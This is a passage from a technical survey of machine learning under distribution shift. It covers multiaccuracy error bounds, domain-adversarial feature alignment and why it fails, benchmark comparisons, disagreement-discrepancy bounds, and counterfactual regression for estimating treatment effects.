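With label noise, the best guarantee so far has the form

$$err_P(h) \le \lambda + opt + \varepsilon,$$

where opt is the smallest source error of any classifier in the class. If nothing has shifted, neither the patients nor the rule for diagnosis, one classifier is best in both places, and λ is twice opt. The bound is then three times opt. For opt = 10% it allows an error of 30%, although an ordinary learner can get close to 10%.

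Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the term opt by training for a different goal. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of a classifier h, which may make random choices, is

$$SMAE(h) = \sup_{f \in H} \big(P(h \ne f) - err_Q(f)\big).$$

It is small if h disagrees with each classifier f at the clinic no more often than the hospital's actual diagnoses disagree with f. The learner can estimate it using only the clinic's records and the hospital's labelled ones. Replacing P by Q gives the *multiaccuracy error*, MAE(h), which comes from research on fairness and complexity theory.

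Two inequalities connect the new quantity to the old ones. The first is

$$SMAE(h) \le MAE(h) + disc_{h,H}(Q,P),$$

where the last term is the localized discrepancy with the whole class as neighbourhood. For any f, moving from the clinic to the hospital changes the disagreement between h and f by at most the localized discrepancy, and at the hospital that disagreement exceeds the error of f by at most MAE(h).

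The second is

$$err_P(h) \le SMAE(h) + \lambda.$$

Let h\* be the classifier that attains λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the share of clinic patients on whom h and h\* disagree. By the definition of SMAE, that share is at most the source error of h\* plus SMAE(h). The source and target errors of h\* add up to λ, so the target error of h is at most λ + SMAE(h).

An existing algorithm can make MAE(h) as small as desired by repeatedly calling an ordinary learner for noisy data. The target error is then at most the sum of λ, the localized discrepancy and ε. With no shift, the bound falls from three times opt to twice opt, or from 30% to 20% in the example.

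The classifier with the better bound is not always the more accurate one. Suppose nothing has shifted, the class contains the opposite of each of its rules, and 10% of diagnoses are wrong at random. The best rule errs on 10% of patients and its opposite on 90%. A classifier with no shift multiaccuracy error may therefore differ from the opposite rule on at most 90% of patients, so it must differ from the best rule on at least 10%, as the noisy diagnoses do. Since its deviations cannot match the random mistakes, its actual error is 18%. Plain training would give an error of 10%, but a bound of 30%.

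Imitation helps against the possibility that the clinic's diagnoses follow some other rule in the class. Stavropoulos proves that SMAE(h) equals the largest value of target error minus λ over all ways of labelling the clinic's patients. In the example, the plain classifier's worst case is a clinic where every patient's diagnosis is the opposite of what the best rule predicts. There the plain classifier's error is 100%, the imitator's is 90%, and λ is 90%. A clinic that is confident its diagnoses have not changed gains little from this protection.

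The new criterion is also useful for theory, because it makes learning without a shift a special case. The old definition did not, because it allowed an error of three times opt, which is much easier to reach than opt. Recent work had shown how to convert a learner that can imitate labels to accuracy ε into an ordinary learner for noisy data with accuracy of about √ε. For halfspaces and Gaussian data, ordinary learning to accuracy ε takes time d^Ω(1/ε²) in the *statistical query* model, which covers algorithms that use data only through approximate averages, as most practical methods do. Substituting √ε for ε gives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for TDS learning under the new definition. The best known algorithm takes d^Õ(1/ε²), so a gap remains. Under the old definition, the known lower bound for halfspaces is only about d^(log 1/ε).

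TDS learning under the new definition is possible with few records exactly when identity testing against the same class is. The Rademacher complexity of the class on the hospital's records determines how many records both need, up to the quadratic gap between m and √m described earlier. This holds even when the hospital's diagnoses contain no errors. The clinic can therefore use the hospital's unlabelled records alone to estimate roughly how many of its own it will need.

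## Training a network to make two domains look alike

The tests in the last section compare raw records, which works badly for images. Two pathology laboratories stain tissue in slightly different colours, so a rule based on the pixels can often identify which laboratory a slide came from. TV and the discrepancy over a rich class of classifiers are then close to 1. But a neural network computes its own description of each image, and a hospital can train the network so that the descriptions of the hospital's slides and the clinic's look alike.

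Split the network into an *encoder* g, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its *features*, and a classifier h, which turns the features into a diagnosis. Let $P_g$ and $Q_g$ be the distributions of features at the clinic and the hospital. The discrepancy bound holds for any kind of input, including features:

$$err_P(h \circ g) \le err_Q(h \circ g) + disc(P_g, Q_g) + \lambda_g,$$

where $\lambda_g$ is the joint error of the best classifier that sees only the features. The hospital can estimate the source error and the discrepancy from its labelled slides and the clinic's unlabelled ones, and it can train g and h to reduce both. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, write the resulting objective, apart from a regularisation term, as

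$$\min_{g,h}\; err_Q(h \circ g) + w \cdot D(P_g, Q_g),$$

where D is a distance between distributions and w is its weight. In practice a smooth loss stands in for the error rate. The objective omits $\lambda_g$, which nobody can measure without the clinic's diagnoses.

### Three penalties

**MMD.** Long and co-authors used this penalty in 2015. At each training step, the computer takes a batch of n source features s and m target features t and adds the squared MMD between them to the loss:

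$$\Big\| \tfrac1n \sum_i k(s_i, \cdot) - \tfrac1m \sum_j k(t_j, \cdot) \Big\|^2.$$

The test class is the unit ball of the kernel's function space. The best test function in this class has a formula, so the method doesn't need a second network to find it.

**An adversarial domain classifier.** Ganin and co-authors introduced domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) in 2016. A second network, C, receives the features and guesses whether they came from the hospital or the clinic. With $L_{dom}$ as its average loss, the objective is

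$$\min_{g,h} \max_C\; err_Q(h \circ g) - w \cdot L_{dom}(C \circ g).$$

The classifier C learns to tell the domains apart, while the encoder learns to make them harder for C to distinguish. A *gradient reversal layer* between the two flips the sign of C's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The test class is the set of yes-or-no rules that C can express, but the penalty is not exactly an IPM because it uses a logarithmic loss. If C had unlimited capacity, the penalty would measure the *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence*, an f-divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

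**Wasserstein-1.** Shen and co-authors proposed this version in 2018. Here the second network outputs a number f(z) for each feature vector z, and training limits its slope to 1:

$$\min_{g,h} \max_{f}\; err_Q(h \circ g) + w\,\big(E_{P_g}[f] - E_{Q_g}[f]\big).$$

TV is missing from this list because it gives no useful gradient for training the encoder. Training changes the encoder in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the objective. Suppose all source features lie at 0 and all target features at θ. The table shows how fast each penalty changes with θ.

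| Penalty | Value | Slope at θ = 1 | Slope at θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| JS divergence, in bits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, unit Gaussian kernel | 2 − 2exp(−θ²/2) | 1.21 | 0.00004 |
| Wasserstein-1 | θ | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the source features all sit at one point and the target features at another. Moving the points closer leaves TV at 1 until they coincide, so its slope is zero everywhere else, and the same is true of the JS divergence. DANN can still train because its domain classifier is a smooth network of limited capacity, whose output changes gradually between the two points. MMD's slope fades once the points are several kernel bandwidths apart, while the slope of the Wasserstein distance does not fade at any distance.

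Even with a useful gradient, neither a small Wasserstein-1 distance nor a small MMD limits the error of a yes-or-no classifier without a further assumption, as the blood-marker example shows. Small batches also make the estimates noisy. In *Order Matters*, Napoli and White (2026) reduce the noise in the MMD penalty by choosing the order in which training draws the data, and they report higher target accuracy on two image benchmarks.

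### Two intervals folded into one

Matching the features of two domains perfectly can still make a classifier fail. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with one number x per patient. At the hospital, x is uniform on [−1, 0], and patients above −1/2 are ill. At the clinic, x is uniform on [1, 2], and patients below 3/2 are ill. The rule "ill when x is between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies every patient correctly in both places, so the joint error λ is 0.

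Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every hospital value and subtracts 1 from every clinic value. Both sets of features are then uniform on [0, 1], so every distance between them, including TV, is 0. But the ill patients lie above 1/2 at the hospital and below 1/2 at the clinic. Any classifier's answer for a given feature value is therefore right at one site and wrong at the other, so its error rates at the two sites add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect at the hospital is wrong about every patient at the clinic. The discrepancy bound still holds because $\lambda_g$ has risen from 0 to 1, but this rise cannot be detected from the training data.

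The encoder could instead have sent x to −x at the hospital while still subtracting 1 at the clinic. The features would again be uniform on [0, 1] in both places, but the ill patients would now lie below 1/2 in both. Source error and distance are zero for both encoders, so the objective has the same value, although the clinic's error is 100% with the first encoder and 0% with the second.

Covariate shift holds for the original inputs, since the rule "ill between −1/2 and 3/2" applies everywhere. It fails for the features, because the encoder gives a healthy hospital patient and an ill clinic patient the same description. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling rules on the features, which is 1 in this example. The bound resembles the earlier TV bound, but uses an IPM built from disagreements between predictors instead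 of TV.

### When the share of ill patients differs

The two intervals contain equal shares of ill patients. When the shares differ, exact alignment causes errors no matter which encoder produces it. Suppose half the hospital's slides show a tumour but only a quarter of the clinic's do. If the features have the same distribution in both places, the classifier labels the same share of slides, p, as tumours in both. Its error is at least |p − 50%| at the hospital and at least |p − 25%| at the clinic, so the two errors add up to at least 25%.

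For imperfect alignment, write $\rho_Q$ and $\rho_P$ for the true shares of tumours. The triangle inequality gives

$$err_Q + err_P \ge |\rho_Q - \rho_P| - d_F(P_g, Q_g)$$

for any test class F that contains the classifier. Replacing TV with a weaker metric therefore does not avoid the problem, since a small distance over the classifier's own class is enough to cause it. Wu and colleagues prove the case with zero distance and zero source error, where the clinic's error is at least the difference in shares.

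Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound with the JS distance, $d_{JS}$, which is the square root of the JS divergence:

$$err_Q + err_P \ge \tfrac12 \big(d_{JS}(\text{labels}) - d_{JS}(\text{features})\big)^2,$$

provided the labels are at least as far apart as the features. The proof has three steps.

1. The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predicted shares in the two places are no further apart than the features.
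2. Within one place, the distance between true and predicted shares is at most the square root of the error.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true shares is at most $d_{JS}(\text{features}) + \sqrt{err_Q} + \sqrt{err_P}$. Squaring gives the result.

With shares of 50% and 25% and identical features, this bound guarantees a total error of at least 2.4%, about a tenth of what the simple count gives. The paper points out that the bound guarantees nothing for the two intervals.

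*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because a lower bound on the errors can rise without the errors themselves rising, and a network trained without alignment may already have errors above the bound.

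Experiments show that too much alignment can reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers among three collections of digit images. Target accuracy rose steeply within 10 iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept improving. The label proportions differed between the collections, which fits the theory, but other changes to the features could produce the same curve. Without labels, a clinic also could not tell when to stop training.

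Wu and colleagues propose a looser requirement: no kind of feature may be more than 1 + β times as common at the clinic as at the hospital. One distance that measures violations is

$$\sup_A \big[P_g(A) - (1+\beta)\,Q_g(A)\big],$$

which equals TV when β is 0 and vanishes whenever the requirement holds. In the example, healthy slides go from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5. With β = 0.5, an encoder can therefore keep healthy and diseased slides apart in both places without penalty. If the two places share a labelling rule on the features, the clinic's error is at most 1 + β times the hospital's, so 2% becomes at most 3%.

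The clinic has to choose β without knowing its share of tumours. If β is too small it forces mistakes, and a large β weakens the bound. Wu and colleagues report better target accuracy when label proportions shift and similar accuracy otherwise. But the relaxation does not help with the two intervals, where the ratio is 1 everywhere and the labels are still reversed.

### What the benchmarks found

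Early results made alignment popular. Wu and colleagues describe strong results for adversarial networks on problems such as moving from grey-scale to colour images, or from product pictures on white backgrounds to photographs in natural settings. But Zhao and colleagues note that Ganin and co-authors had already reported a failure, on transfer between the digit collections MNIST and SVHN.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. WILDS is a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, such as new hospitals, countries or cameras. The researchers added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its datasets. They compared ordinary training on source labels with DANN and with CORAL, which penalises differences between the means and covariances of the features and is in effect an IPM over quadratic polynomials. In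 more than 600 experiments, they tuned every method on labelled data from validation domains separate from the final test domains. The table gives scores on the target data, where higher is better, for the six datasets on which they ran both DANN and CORAL.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours on slides from a new hospital, accuracy | 82.0% | 77.9% | 68.4% |
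| Land use in later satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Animals seen by new camera traps, F1 score averaged over species | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| Wealth in new countries, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Activity of new molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Star ratings by new reviewers, accuracy at the 10th percentile | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

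Ordinary training did best on all six, although DANN's shortfalls on the satellite and camera images were well within the variation between runs. On the tumour slides, accuracy had a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points between runs. The implementation of DANN was probably sound, because it beat ordinary training on a standard benchmark with a shift from photographs to sketches.

Pre-training the network on the unlabelled slides with a self-supervised method, which needs no diagnoses, raised accuracy to 91.4%. Ordinary training had already improved from 70.8% to 82.0% with augmentation that included varying the colours of the training images to imitate differences in staining. Colour variation uses knowledge of what differs between laboratories, whereas an alignment penalty treats every difference as something to remove.

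The results of more recent comparisons depend heavily on how researchers choose settings. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) reports that DANN gained 9.4% over an ordinary network on a set of office images, while a deep version of CORAL gained 0.4%. These figures use each method's highest accuracy on the target data during training. Finding that peak requires target labels, and DANN's rise and fall on digits shows that the peak can be far from the final accuracy. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) selects settings without target labels, and reports that earlier benchmarks that also did this found much lower performance for deep adaptation methods.

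*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares ordinary training of a pretrained network with CDAN, a variant of DANN whose domain classifier also takes the predicted class as input. The comparison covers six transfers between office-object images from Amazon, a webcam and a digital camera. CDAN was better on two transfers, equal on one and worse on three. It scored 10 points higher than ordinary training from digital camera to Amazon and 13 points lower from Amazon to webcam.

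A good starting network seems to matter more than the penalty. *PAS* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which modern pre-training alone beat the best adaptation methods, no adaptation method won consistently, and some hurt performance. Adaptation can also depend on pre-training to work at all. In one of those studies, on adapting from synthetic to real images, no method beat the source-only baseline unless the network was pre-trained.

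Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, find a similar pattern in text. They trained a small network to recognise positive and negative reviews from the features of several fixed language models. On film reviews, which resemble the training data, the alignment penalties changed the F1 score by at most 0.006. On financial news, DANN and MMD together raised the smallest model's score from 0.309 to 0.637. For a model already trained on financial text, DANN lowered the score from 0.902 to 0.796. The financial test set had only 93 sentences, so the last difference amounts to about ten of them.

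### A bound for one real network

None of these experiments gives the clinic a bound on its own error. The critic method described earlier, from *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* by Rosenfeld and Garg, can supply one. It starts from an identity. The *disagreement discrepancy* between the deployed classifier h and another classifier h' is

$$\Delta(h, h') = P(h \ne h') - Q(h \ne h').$$

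If the true rule y\* is the same in both domains, then $err_P(h) = err_Q(h) + \Delta(h, y^*)$. Since y\* is unknown, the method trains a critic h' to maximize $\Delta(h, h')$ and assumes that $\Delta(h, y^*) \le \Delta(h, h')$.

The critic is a linear classifier on the network's features, or on its *logits*, the scores it gives to each class. The researchers measure the critic's disagreement on held-out images, so the richness of its class does not enter the sampling error. With $n_Q$ source images, $n_P$ target images and failure probability δ, the bound is

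$$err_P(h) \le \widehat{err}_Q(h) + \hat\Delta(h, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_Q + 4n_P)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_Q\,n_P}},$$

where hats mark sample estimates. For δ = 0.01 and 10,000 images from each place, the last term is 0.03. Some of the test shifts had as few as 68 target images, which makes it at least 0.18.

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. The reasons to accept it are therefore that a true labelling rule is not chosen to make a particular network fail, and that the bound has held on past shifts. They tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks with several training methods and δ = 0.01. The table compares it with *average thresholded confidence*, which estimates accuracy from the network's confidence. "Gap" is the average absolute difference between predicted and true accuracy, and "held" is the share of cases in which the true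 error did not exceed the prediction.

| Method | Gap, other training | Held, other training | Gap, adversarial training | Held, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.07 | 30% | 0.08 | 18% |
| Critic on features | 0.28 | 100% | 0.19 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 0.15 | 99% | 0.09 | 75% |

For a network with 80% accuracy at the clinic, a typical guarantee from the logits would be about 65%. That is loose, but the confidence estimate overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases with non-adversarial training.

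The bound failed more often after adversarial training for a reason that Rosenfeld and Garg predicted. A critic with discrepancy Δ gives a domain classifier that answers "source" where the critic agrees with h and "target" where it disagrees. When both domains are equally likely, this classifier's accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. Training an encoder to make domain classifiers fail therefore also lowers the discrepancy critics can reach, whether or not the network's diagnoses have improved. In the extreme case of the two intervals, once the encoder has slid them together, no critic on the features has a positive discrepancy, and the bound puts the clinic's error at 0 when it is 100%.

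### Tighter bounds and stronger critics

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that the critics are needlessly pessimistic where the two domains overlap. An image common in both domains trains the critic to agree with the network when it appears as a source example and to disagree when it appears as a target one. Their method trains a domain classifier and gives less weight to disagreement on target images that look like source images. It assumes that, within the overlap, the network errs no more often on target than on source images. For networks trained without adversarial penalties, the average gap with logits fell from 0.15 to 0.12. The tighter bound held in 93% of cases, short of its nominal 99%, while the earlier bound held in 99%.

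*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem that makes critics too weak. Gradient-based training cannot optimise disagreement directly, so it uses a smooth loss. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's score for the class the network predicts with its average score for the other classes. Suppose there are ten classes, and the critic gives the network's class a score of 2, one other class 3 and the rest −10. The critic already disagrees with the network, but its average score for the other classes is about −8.6, so the loss is still about 10.6.

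Marchant and colleagues prove that with more than two classes, minimising this loss can miss the largest disagreement discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. With ten classes, the mistake occurs on images that are between 56% and 100% as common at the source as at the target. Because these images are more common at the target, the best critic disagrees with the network on them, but the critic that minimises the loss agrees. Underestimating the discrepancy gives a bound that looks tight but may be false.

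The replacement loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the network's class. It is 0.31 in the ten-class example, and minimising it does lead to the largest discrepancy in the limit. The new loss matched or beat the old one in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. The resulting bounds were better calibrated, but they still rely on an assumption that better optimisation does not make true, and with either loss they failed more often than δ allows when δ was small.

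A good critic can also detect harmful shifts. Marchant and colleagues trained critics to do this from only 10 target patients, using heart-disease records with five severity levels. The test ranked a shifted sample above an unshifted one 91% of the time with their loss and 82% of the time with an earlier loss.

### Clinics that have supplied no data

Sometimes the hospital must train before it has seen any image from the clinic. In *domain generalization*, the learner has labelled data from several source domains and no data from the target. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats the domains as random draws from a population of domains and bounds the average error over that population.

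The analysis starts from a bound by Gouk and co-authors, which uses the Rademacher complexity of the loss on sets of images, one from each source domain. With five hospitals, each set has five slides. Any network that can fit arbitrary labels on five slides has a complexity of 1/2 there. The bound doubles this complexity, so it is at least 1 however many slides each hospital supplies, because the limiting factor is the number of hospitals.

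Wang and colleagues treat each domain as a point in a space of feature distributions with a Wasserstein distance. They derive a confidence term that depends on the curvature of the feature space and on how similar the domains are. To measure similarity, they square the ratio of each allowed domain's density to the average domain's density, and average the result over the average domain. If C is the largest of these averages, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{C-1}$. Ten equally common hospitals whose feature distributions don't overlap have C = 10 and a similarity of 1/3.

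Despite the use of the Wasserstein distance, this condition is stricter than closeness in TV. C − 1 is the χ² divergence, an f-divergence, and the TV between any domain and the average is at most half of √(C − 1). High likeness therefore implies a small TV, and moving all the features at one hospital slightly can destroy the likeness. The theory also assumes covariate shift on the features, which the sliding encoder violates. Even when the assumption holds, the bound concerns the average over hospitals, and one hospital may do much worse.

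## Estimating the effect of a treatment a patient did not receive

Distribution shift can also arise inside a single hospital. Suppose a doctor wants to know what a drug would do for the next patient. The hospital has records of outcomes with the drug only for patients who took it, and doctors did not choose those patients at random. A model trained on these records must then predict for patients who differ from the ones it learned from.

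Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, $Y_1$ with the drug and $Y_0$ without it, but we can observe only one of them. The aim is to estimate the average effect for patients with record $x$, $\tau(x) = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid x]$.

Suppose half the patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. A month later, severe patients score 50 on a health scale with the drug and 40 without it, and mild patients score 90 with it and 80 without it. The drug adds 10 points for everyone. But the treated patients average 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 and the untreated ones average 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80 = 72, so comparing these averages makes the drug appear to lower scores by 14 points.

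Severity is a *confounder*, because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Comparing patients of equal severity gives the right answer, 10, under two conditions:

- **Overlap.** Every kind of patient has some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it.
- **No hidden confounding.** Among patients with the same record, who gets the drug does not depend on the potential outcomes.

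Under the second condition, the treated and untreated patients differ by a covariate shift. Learning $Y_1$ uses the treated patients as the source and the untreated patients as the target, and learning $Y_0$ reverses these roles.

### From seen outcomes to unseen ones

Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, bound the error with an IPM. Their network has one encoder, which turns a record into features r, and two heads, $h_1$ and $h_0$, which predict the outcomes with and without the drug. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the distributions of features among treated and untreated patients, and let $\ell_1(r)$ be the expected squared error of $h_1$ for patients with features r. The hospital can measure the average of $\ell_1$ on treated patients, but not on untreated ones. If B is the multiplier of the loss, the basic inequality gives

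$$E_{p_0}[\ell_1] \le E_{p_1}[\ell_1] + B \cdot d_F(p_1, p_0),$$

and the same holds for $h_0$ with the groups exchanged. Three steps lead from here to the effect.

1. The error in the estimated effect is the error of $h_1$ minus that of $h_0$. The square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the squares, so it is enough to bound each head's error over all patients.
2. Let u be the share of patients who took the drug. The loss of $h_1$ over everybody is u times its loss on the treated plus 1 − u times its loss on the untreated, which is at most $E_{p_1}[\ell_1] + (1-u)B\,d_F$. For $h_0$ the bound is $E_{p_0}[\ell_0] + uB\,d_F$.
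3. In the sum, the distance appears exactly once. Part of each head's loss is random variation in the outcomes, which does not count as an error in the effect. If σ² is the smaller of the two outcomes' average variances given the record, we can subtract it for each head.

The result is

$$E[(\hat\tau - \tau)^2] \le 2\big(E_{p_1}[\ell_1] + E_{p_0}[\ell_0] + B \cdot d_F(p_1,p_0) - 2\sigma^2\big).$$

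In a randomised trial the distance is 0, and only the two ordinary prediction errors remain.

The training method, *counterfactual regression* (CFR), minimises the prediction error on observed outcomes plus α times the distance between the two groups' features. The distance is either Wasserstein-1 or MMD, as in the alignment penalties of the last section. With α = 0 the method is called TARNet.

### Why the encoder must be invertible

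The proof treats the loss as a single function of the features, which is valid if the encoder never gives two different records the same features. Treated and untreated patients with features r then have the same record, and without hidden confounding they have the same expected loss. If the encoder merges records, the expected loss at r can differ between the groups, because each group can have a different mix of the merged records.

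In the extreme case, the encoder gives every patient the same features. The distance is then 0, and $h_1$ predicts 58 for every patient. Its mean squared error is 256 on the treated patients and 832 on the untreated ones, so the inequality above is false. The estimated effect is −14 for everyone. The folded intervals of the last section failed for the same reason.

Invertibility also rules out TV as a penalty. Under an invertible encoder, every event among records corresponds to one event among features with the same probability, so training cannot change TV. It can change Wasserstein-1 and MMD, because they depend on where the features lie. Suppose the record includes how far the patient lives from the pharmacy, which influences who gets the drug but not the outcome. If the encoder divides this number by 1,000, it contributes almost nothing to the Wasserstein-1 distance, and the loss need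 not change any faster as the features vary.

Penalties based on KL divergence have the same limitation as TV. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the gap between seen and unseen outcomes by the square root of the mutual information between record and treatment. An invertible encoder leaves mutual information unchanged, so the penalty can only work by making the encoder discard part of the record.

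The encoder could shrink severity by a factor of 1,000 too. The loss would then change 1,000 times as fast along that feature, and B would rise to match. For Wasserstein-1, the proof by Shalit and colleagues gives

$$B \le K(b K_L + M\rho).$$

K measures how fast the distribution of outcomes changes with the record, which is an unknown property of the disease. The slope of the heads is at most bK. $K_L$ is the steepest slope of the loss, and M is the total loss over all possible outcomes. ρ is the ratio of the most to the least that the encoder stretches any small distance, and it grows without limit as the encoder comes close to merging records.

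Nobody can compute B during training, so Shalit and colleagues absorb it into the fixed weight α. They normalise the features so that shrinking all of them together does not lower the objective. The network can still shrink them along a single direction, though, and the objective does not penalise the resulting rise in B. The objective also does not keep the encoder invertible.

### Why there is no joint error

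Here the scaled loss is itself a test function, so the proof does not need the third classifier that introduced the joint error λ into the discrepancy bound. The resulting bound is therefore also tighter when there is no distribution shift, since λ is usually positive even then.

The bound assumes no hidden confounding, which observational data cannot test. Suppose the hospital never recorded severity. All records in the example then look the same, the distance between the groups is 0, and the estimated effect is again −14. In ordinary domain adaptation, a difference between the two labelling rules makes λ large, but here it makes the bound false, and the hospital cannot detect this from its records.

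### Discarding information and reweighting patients

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, criticise balancing in general. They prove that passing the data through an encoder can never raise the discrepancy or lower the joint error. The training objective includes the discrepancy but not the joint error, so it rewards discarding information even when it predicts the outcome.

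They also argue that the distance between the groups is the wrong thing to penalise. With overlap, no hidden confounding and enough data, an ordinary regression in each group gives the right effect however different the groups are. Balancing can therefore help only when data are limited or overlap is poor. A small distance also doesn't guarantee good overlap. In one of their examples, the MMD is smaller for two populations that barely overlap than for two where the source fully covers the target.

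Weighting patients can balance the groups without discarding anything. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (Johansson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to weighted groups. To predict how untreated patients would have scored with the drug, we weight each treated patient by $p_0/p_1$, which is 0.25 for severe cases and 4 for mild ones. The weighted treated patients average 82, exactly what the untreated patients would have averaged with the drug. The untreated patients actually averaged 72, so the drug's effect on them is 10. The weighting reduces the distance between the groups to 0 without changing the encoder.

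With uneven weights, the 1,000 treated patients in this example carry about as much information as 308 equally weighted ones. Johansson and colleagues therefore train the weights together with the network and penalise uneven ones. They prove that the trained predictor approaches the best one in its class as the data grow, provided that overlap holds, there is no hidden confounding and the encoder is invertible. Weighting reduces the pressure on the encoder to discard information, but the theory still assumes that the encoder discards none.

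### Infants and job training

Shalit and colleagues tested CFR on two datasets. The first comes from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised trial of home visits and child care for premature infants. To create a shift, an earlier researcher removed all treated children with non-white mothers, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children, each with 25 recorded features. The outcomes are simulated, so the true effects are known. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulations.

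The second dataset, Jobs, has real outcomes. It combines a randomised trial of job training (297 treated and 425 untreated people) with 2,490 untreated people from a survey. The researchers could judge predictions only on the randomised part, so they estimated the *policy risk*, in effect the unemployment rate if training went to the people the model predicted would benefit. All scores are for people whose data was not used to fit the model, and lower is better.

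| Method | IHDP, error in individual effects | IHDP, error in average effect | Jobs, policy risk | Jobs, error in average effect on the treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (TARNet) | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| MMD penalty | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Wasserstein penalty | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Causal forest | 3.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The MMD here used a linear kernel, which compares only the groups' average features, yet it did nearly as well as Wasserstein-1. On IHDP, each penalty reduced the error in estimated individual effects by about a fifth. On Jobs, the penalties did not change the policy risk, and a causal forest, a method built from decision trees, did slightly better. The differences in the last column are within the variation between data splits. Jobs is also a weak test of balancing because it is scored on randomised people, whose treated and untreated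 groups have no shift between them.

Johansson and colleagues found that the error on IHDP fell as the penalty strength α increased to about 1 and rose again above 2. With learned weights, the network was less sensitive to an overly strong penalty.

The large lead of neural networks on IHDP depends on how the outcomes were simulated. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, note that one potential outcome is exponential in the features and the other is linear, so the effect is as hard to learn as the outcomes. Across 100 simulations, the standard deviation of the true effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51, and a few extreme runs largely determine the average score. Forests did better than networks in the runs where effects varied little. When they changed the simulation to make the effect a linear function, the causal forest did best throughout.

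### The method in 2025 and 2026

CFR is now mainly a baseline. *TLRNet* (2026) still lists 0.95 for TARNet and 0.76 for CFR on IHDP, and *GeoACE* (2026) includes CFR's MMD and Wasserstein versions among eleven comparison methods. *Multiple Treatments Causal Effects Estimation with Task Embeddings and Balanced Representation Learning* (2025) extends the bound to many treatments but keeps the theory's main assumption, that the encoder is invertible.

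Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025) examine the penalty most directly, in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*. They argue that the two parts of the objective conflict, because predicting outcomes well stretches the regions where outcomes change quickly, while balancing contracts the regions where the groups differ. The parts are compatible only if effects vary little wherever overlap is poor. That is true of IHDP, where balancing helped, but there is no general reason to expect it. An invertible encoder avoids the bias from merged records, but it cannot compress a long record into a few useful features.

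Their alternative corrects the network's predictions using each patient's probability of treatment, estimated from the full record. One version starts from the predicted effect and adds the patient's prediction error (outcome minus prediction) divided by the probability of the treatment they received, with the sign reversed for untreated patients. With the encoder that gives everyone the same features, the predicted effect is −14. A treated severe patient scores 8 below the prediction of 58, so the correction is −8/0.8 = −10. An untreated severe patient scores 32 below the prediction of 72, so the correction is 32/0.2 = 160. Since 80% of severe patients are treated, their average correction is 24, which raises the estimated effect to 10. The estimate for mild patients is also 10. The correction works because the treatment probabilities still depend on severity, which the features have lost.

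On 77 simulated datasets from a 2016 competition, this kind of correction improved the effect estimates of CFR in 67% to 75% of runs, those of the reweighted version in 71% to 75%, and those of TARNet in 67% to 69%. Because TARNet also improved, the results support the correction but do not show that the penalty itself does harm. Melnychuk and colleagues advise against balancing unless there is reason to think that effects vary little where overlap is poor.

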